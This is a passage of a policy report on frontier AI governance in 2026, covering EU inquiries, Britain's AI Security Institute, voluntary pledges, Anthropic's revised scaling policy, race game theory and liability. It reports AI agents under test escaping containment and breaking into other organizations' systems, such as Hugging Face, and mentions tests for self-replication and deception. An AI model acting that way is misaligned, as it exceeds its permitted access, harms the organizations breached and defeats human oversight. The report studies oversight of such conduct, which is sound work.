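The office soon had a more urgent subject, the summer's incidents in which agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel that advises the office. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says she also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organizations.

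On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents. Virkkunen explained why to reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

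The European reporting rules have worked better than those in SB 53, which, by the state's interpretation, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. But no reporting rule can make a company disclose information it does not have.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the office could act only after containment had failed, though checking the containment beforehand would be more useful.

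The Commission may have a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could answer that the duty covers only released models. They might also object that the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

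OpenAI and Anthropic sent their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Several outlets had written since October that an investigation was under way, but a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission had fined neither company. If it opens a case, it will also have to deal with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to single out American firms.

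## Britain: a strong testing institute and no frontier AI law

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest government teams in the world for testing frontier models, but no British law obliges a developer to give the institute access to a model, report a loss of control or hold back a dangerous release. The European Union, by contrast, passed a law before it had the technical means to apply it. The British government promised in July 2024 to regulate the most powerful developers, but by 4 December 2026, 37 months after the Bletchley declaration, it had still not introduced a bill.

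### What the institute can measure

The government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasize crime and national security. In 2025 the institute reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By comparison, the EU's AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety in 2026. The autumn 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK.

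A company gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Some staff give the model tasks of known difficulty, in hacking or biology for example, and record how often it succeeds. Others try to get past its safeguards. The institute sends its findings to the company, which decides what to do. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the institute had run more than 30 tests in about two months against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception. There are no legal consequences if a model crosses one of these lines.

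The institute's cyber tests, which are much like METR's time horizon, measure the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone. The institute found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster (IT Pro, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Even at the eight-month rate, the tasks would have become about 12 times longer between the government's promise in July 2024 and December 2026.

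It can also measure whether defences are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart. Expert testers needed about ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. But they eventually found weaknesses in every system they tested.

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports their view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. This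 is an expert judgement about the future, so it deserves less confidence than the measurements. But it came from the government's own specialists, so ministers cannot easily dismiss it as campaigning.

### How the promised law slipped

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a policy white paper that set out five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness. It created no new legal duties and asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, so the medicines regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in medical devices. Lord Harper, a minister in that government, still defended this approach in a June 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to weigh the principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

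At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none specializes in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In February 2026, regulators told MPs that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation. More money would still leave each regulator overseeing only the AI used in its own field. A regulator of banks or hospitals can act when a bank or hospital uses AI, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had used them in a regulated field.

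Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the government repeated the commitment in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, but did not name a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would follow in 2025. It would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute more independent of ministers.

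The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle was planning a larger bill for the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright. Musicians, writers and their supporters in the Lords had just held up a separate data bill for months over AI companies' use of creative work as training data. Combining the two subjects made safety rules for a few developers depend on settling a dispute that involved whole industries. The government was still reporting progress on that dispute in December (UK Parliament, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update*, 2025).

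The frontier bill might not have achieved much anyway. In evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with existing systems such as ChatGPT.

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). When a member of Parliament asked for a timetable in January, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not speculate" about laws for future sessions, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. In February he argued on principle that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". That rule is reasonable for most AI, but the 2024 promise was about the small minority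 of systems it leaves out.

The latest King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills (Osborne Clarke, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). None was an AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). One of them, a bill on regulating for growth, would let companies try out new products under relaxed rules. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to that bill and to the institute's work (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

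Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that month, but the government's AI update in September again listed no frontier bill. The government also declined to support the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. In the same month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill.

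Ministers have since avoided promising a frontier AI law. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Narayan's assurance in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, replied that he had offered no new powers or timetable. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

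British ministers do not face the obstacles that stop bills in Washington. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024, there is no president to veto a bill, and by convention the Lords do not block a governing party's manifesto promises. Yet the government never introduced the frontier AI bill it had promised. Growth, copyright and relations with Washington are real concerns, but ministers chose to put them ahead of that promise.

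### When Washington interrupted access

The main argument for leaving access voluntary is that it has worked. Companies have let the institute study unreleased models and their safeguards, and testers may learn more from engineers who want their help than from lawyers following a legal order. A demanding law could also lead American companies to release models in Britain later, or not at all. De Zoete wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models representing large jumps in capability. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, for example.

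But Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. The company said only a group of American organizations could use the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted time to secure its own systems first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US had made the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

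On 11 October, a little over two weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed course (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. The next day, he announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

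Supporters of voluntary access can argue that a friendly relationship solved the problem faster than a court could have. A British law might not have helped. A law requiring testing before a model went on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. A broader law would have made Anthropic choose between a British order and a request from its own government.

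Even so, the episode undermines one reason for delaying the law. Ministers had postponed the bill partly to stay close to the US government, which interrupted the institute's access anyway. Under a voluntary system, access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

The fear that legal duties would end companies' cooperation also looks exaggerated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the EU's code of practice, which includes outside evaluation, and have kept working with the British institute. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so companies might resist stricter duties there more readily.

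### Whether the findings change a release

The institute's work has led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, some of which had led to fixes. Anthropic said the same month that the institute's findings had helped persuade it to redesign part of its protection against misuse. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither describes a cancelled or postponed release. They show that findings can lead to changes when the company agrees with them and the fix is affordable.

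The harder case is when the institute thinks a model is too dangerous but its developer wants to release it. The institute could warn ministers, but there is no frontier AI law that either could use to stop the release. *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

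The committee listed ten gaps, including a lack of defined limits on acceptable risk, which seems to conflict with the minister's "clear red lines". The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* says developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament.

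| Question | Position in December 2026 | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Mainly each developer | Ministers, answerable to Parliament |
| Can officials test a model before release? | If the developer agrees | Yes, under a legal power |
| Must safety claims have an outside check? | No | Yes, when the regulator requires it |
| Must a developer report loss of control? | No general duty | Yes, including near misses |
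| Who can delay or prohibit a release? | The developer | A new regulator |

The new regulator would be separate from the institute, so the people who test a model would not be the ones who punish its developer. This partly addresses the worry about trust. But the regulator would rely on the institute's evidence, so a company might still share less with the institute. It would gain less by withholding evidence if the regulator could also demand it directly.

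### A cyber bill in place of a frontier bill

The government is instead adding some AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting services such as health, energy and water. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help officials learn how AI-related incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would come later.

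Commentators disagree about the amendment's reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller's company stands to gain from stricter monitoring, but he cites an exchange in which an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover and the minister said he might have to write to her.

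Narayan had said the changes would include the reporting of near misses, but Miller says companies would report them voluntarily, if at all. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute, and the government has so far rejected calls for a single cyber regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so a hospital would have a deadline for reporting a serious attack by a rogue AI agent, but the agent's developer might not.

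Britain has been more willing to spend money than to legislate. The same Budget included £165 million for work on biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the security package containing this money as protection for both the public and investors. Officials have also used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then patched. This is close to the kind of incentive that Brundage said governments had neglected in 2025. But the biological work depends partly on OpenAI and Anthropic, which are contributing up to £200 million in model access and credits and which a frontier law would regulate.

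On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He promised to pass the cyber bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

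Parliamentary sessions usually last about a year, so the bill that MPs want in the next session would probably not appear before the spring of 2027. If the government introduced it that May, Parliament would begin debating it at least 42 months after Bletchley.

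## Voluntary pledges by companies and states, 2023 to 2026

A head of government can announce a voluntary pledge within weeks because it needs no legislation. Companies like pledges because they help write them and rarely face a penalty for breaking them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise. A company can abandon a pledge whenever it chooses, unless a legislature makes it a legal duty, as California did when SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory.

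### The White House and Bletchley

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made eight commitments. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, protect the models' weights, share information about risks, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also agreed to help outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, research harm to society, and work on problems such as cancer. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The promises were to last until laws on the same subjects came into force.

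Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on public evidence of what they had done. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A company that scored zero may still guard its weights well without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot tell because the pledge did not require companies to report.

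The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration, which promised policies on frontier risks as well as shared science. They delivered the science but few of the policies.

At the same summit, leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the main developers had not given Britain's institute that access. Access improved later, as the institute's record of tests shows.

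### From Seoul to New Delhi

The most specific promises came at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

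About half of the 20 companies that signed at Seoul published their safety frameworks by the deadline, several of them in the last week or so. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. Even if all 12 had signed at Seoul, the other eight signatories were about a year late by then.

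The frameworks that did appear were weak by the standards of older industries. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) judged 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical fields, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that copied the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks would have scored 52%. Few frameworks quantified tolerable risk or clearly specified what would make the company stop, although the Seoul commitments had called for limits of this kind.

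Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British MPs and peers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, said it was keeping them. No regulator or court was responsible for deciding who was right.

By the time of the Paris summit, governments had lost much of their interest in severe risks. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement did too little to address national security and global governance. Their refusal made little practical difference because the statement imposed no duties and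 hardly mentioned catastrophe.

Both countries did endorse the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, joining China and others among more than 80 signatory countries and organizations. It was easier to sign because it was non-binding and focused on access to AI, skills and growth. Companies made similarly modest new promises to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Nobody was still pressing them to say when they would stop, as they had been asked to do in Seoul two summits earlier.

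### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after the break-ins of that summer, Donald Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duty (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The AI Responsibility Accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks it. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the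 problems get fixed.

Unlike SB 53, the Accord includes an outside check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what counts as a pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls such an arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but METR's staff member told California's senators of the same "soft pressure" on evaluators.

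The administration has taken some steps to carry out the Accord. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

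As of 4 December, 66 days after the signing, no deadline had fallen due. Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards against which the auditor could judge it. Still, these are short deadlines with an observable result, which most of the earlier pledges lacked. By February it should be clear whether six auditors have started work.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

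Anthropic is the clearest case of a company weakening its own pledge, and it had done more than any other company to make safety frameworks normal. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first such framework. The policy set out capability levels in advance, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic pledged to pause if it reached a level without the safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

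Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stricter ones planned for future models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

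Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this uncertain evidence persuaded few of them.

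It also blamed politics, writing that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. Some of the safeguards might also be beyond any one company. RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, has concluded that nobody can currently secure model weights against the best-equipped state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

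Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as many people believed. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025.

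Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive pause. They conclude that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would break, and they value the public risk reports that version 3.0 introduced. Anthropic must publish these every three to six months and explain in them why it decided to go ahead.

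Critics reply that the promise was useful because breaking it would have been embarrassing. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is replacing hard commitments with arguments that it judges reasonable itself. Williams and Freund share part of this worry. They argue that a real pause would have shown the world that a leading developer thought the danger was serious, and that a report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that other companies may now weaken their promises without publishing anything in return.

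The policy still makes some conditional promises in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close rivals can make such a case and it cannot. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the table of contents still listed the appendix.

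The change is hard to reconcile with the pledge that Anthropic and other companies made in Seoul not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves. That pledge had no exception for what a rival might do.

### The race argument in numbers

Anthropic's reasoning is a version of the race argument, which holds that a developer gains nothing by stopping alone. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, turned the argument into a set of simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If either player builds, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster in which neither wins anything and both lose 10 units, in addition to the 1 unit lost by each player who built.

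If both pause, each gets 0. A player who builds alone can expect (1 − *p*) × 9 + *p* × (−11), or 9 − 20*p*, and the one who paused loses 10 either way. If both build, each can expect −1 − 10*p*. With a 10% chance of disaster, the payoffs to developers A and B, in that order, are:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| **A builds** | 7, −10 | −2, −2 |

If B pauses, A does better by building (7 instead of 0). If B builds, A still does better by building (−2 instead of −10). The same is true for B, so both build and each loses 2, although both would prefer a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in this position can sincerely want everyone to stop and still correctly judge that stopping alone would leave it worse off.

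A higher chance of disaster changes the game:

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival builds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build | Both build |
| 45% to 90% | Pause | Build | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Above 90% | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

The middle row is an assurance game. Neither developer wants to build if the other will hold back, but each is afraid of being the only one to hold back. In Grace's example, which uses a 50% chance of disaster, a developer should pause only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. Such confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. If five others are each 95% likely to pause, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is only about 77%.

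Verification helps most in the assurance game, because a developer that sees the others have stopped has no reason to continue. In the prisoner's dilemma it isn't enough by itself, since proof that a rival has paused makes building alone more attractive. The rival must also be able to respond to cheating. At a 10% chance of disaster, if inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other developer to start building again, the cheat gets −2 instead of 7. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 7/9 (about 78%). A law can change the payoffs directly. A fine of more than 8 units for building would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did.

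These units are invented, and the 10 units assigned to disaster are doubtful, because a catastrophe would be much worse than losing a market. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead, the prisoner's dilemma would end when the chance of disaster reached about 8%, not 45%. Some people in the industry put the danger higher than that. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, estimates a risk of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade. AP reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly". People with these beliefs should be willing to stop if everybody else does, and one leading developer, quoted by Lawfare, has said it expects it would stop if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

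But a board that counts only the company's own losses, not the public's, may be in a prisoner's dilemma even when society as a whole is not, and voluntary pledges do not change that.

A rival's refusal to stop is not sufficient reason to speed up, as another of Grace's models shows. In this model, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half the value of your safety work carries over to the rival's system. The best choice is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance to win. The result depends heavily on the rival using the research, and Grace calls her models flawed.

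*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal published by GovAI, describes four ways for AI developers to pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities. They could pause under public pressure alone, agree among themselves to pause, let one shared auditor decide, or obey a law that requires it. The second and third options raise problems under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. According to an article in Lawfare, uncertainty about what the law allows already discourages companies from cooperating on safety. Governments could remove that obstacle without deciding how dangerous AI is, for instance by stating which safety agreements are lawful.

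### The same problem between states

Governments also make the race argument, usually about China. Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, explains why a binding agreement looked out of reach before the autumn of 2026. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and sees no reason to limit them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. Even if leaders on both sides feared a catastrophe enough to be in an assurance game, where each would stop if sure the other would too, neither could get the evidence it would need.

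In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It does not let either side check what the other is building, so it does little to change their incentives or create the confidence that a joint slowdown requires.

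Rivals have accepted inspection before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Models are harder to count than missiles because their weights can be copied onto ordinary storage. But the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could find those. It is harder to show what the chips are doing without revealing secrets that China and American companies want to protect.

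Grace makes two points against fatalism. First, if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose a mutual slowdown and get one. Second, countries have held back from some valuable technologies, such as human cloning, without much formal coordination. But cloning offers no military advantage, so it is a weak guide to how states will treat a technology they expect to decide wars.

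### Companies that ask governments to slow everyone

If no developer can safely stop alone, the obvious remedy is for governments to slow them all together. Employees of AI companies asked for this in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Leaders of those companies were moving in the same direction. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that earlier measures "are not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he still saw international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to shut autocracies out.

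On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed work.

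Sceptics object that a company risks little by asking for rules it does not expect to get. They argue that it gains a reputation for responsibility while carrying on as before, and that if a law is passed, the company has already helped to shape it. Some of the record supports this view. Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely", and Williams and Freund think the company campaigns for it less than its own argument requires. Seventeen days after the essay, Amodei signed an accord that contained no legal duty.

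Companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. Over eleven months, Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, according to an estimate from The Information cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would make the computing agreements much harder to pay for.

The objection applies more to some people and companies than to others. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic days before the essay, saying the companies were "gambling with our lives". He had little to gain from a lobbying tactic. Anthropic can also cite its donations in support of AI safeguards and its decision to let METR's researchers in. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it has asked California for stricter rules while its president backs the super PAC Leading the Future.

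A company can show that it is serious about safety without waiting for its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing who has the authority to stop a model, whether anyone has ever used or tested that authority, and how long checking takes compared with building. This would expose a company to criticism but would not force it to slow down or reveal how its models work, so competition is no excuse for refusing. Supporting a specific bill that might pass is a harder test, which most of the large companies failed over SB 1047. They will face the same choice in Congress in 2027, and AP reports that it is still unclear how much oversight they would accept.

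## Liability, audits, insurance and rewards: changing what developers gain and lose

Lawmakers can change what a developer gains or loses without telling it how to build a model. They can make it pay for the damage its systems cause or require it to carry insurance, or they can buy products that use AI for the public good. Officials don't need to know in advance which safeguards work, because the developer has a reason to find out. Still, governments have been slow to adopt most of these measures.

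### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually understands its product better than a regulator does. But it cannot pay more than it owns, so it may ignore the part of a very large harm that exceeds its assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

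Let *x* be what a developer spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that spending, *H* the harm an accident would do, and *A* the developer's assets. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H* is as small as possible. The developer instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*), where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of *H* and *A*.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm from 10% to 2%. Expected harm falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, so society is $3 billion better off after paying for the precaution. But a developer with $5 billion in assets can pay at most that much in damages. The precaution cuts its expected payment from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion, so it would spend $1 billion to save $0.4 billion, and it skips the precaution. Any developer with less than $12.5 billion to lose would do the same.

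| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it, before the $1 billion | Saving | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for all harm, assets of $50 billion or more | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| Liability for all harm, assets of $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | No |
| Liability only for carelessness, assets of $5 billion | $0.5 billion | None | $0.5 billion | No |
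| Compulsory insurance for the full harm, priced by risk | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance at one price for everyone | $5 billion | $5 billion | None | No |

A duty of care makes a developer liable only if it was careless. A developer that takes the precaution owes nothing after an accident, but this saves it only half of what the precaution costs. The duty works better if a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt. A $2 billion fine with a 60% chance of detection costs a careless developer $1.2 billion on average, more than the precaution costs. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too small to change the developer's decision.

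Compulsory insurance changes the developer's decision through the premium. To cover the full $50 billion, an insurer must charge a careless developer at least $5 billion, which in this example is everything the company owns, and a careful one at least $1 billion. The careless company has to improve or close. This works only if the insurer can tell careless developers from careful ones, since a developer that pays the same premium either way saves nothing by being careful.

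The leading companies are now much richer than the developer in the example. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. But some of the feared harms are also much larger than $50 billion. If a pandemic did $5 trillion of damage, the same reduction in risk would be worth $400 billion to society but only $16 billion to a developer with $200 billion in assets. Liability would provide no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that killed most people, because nobody would be left to sue.

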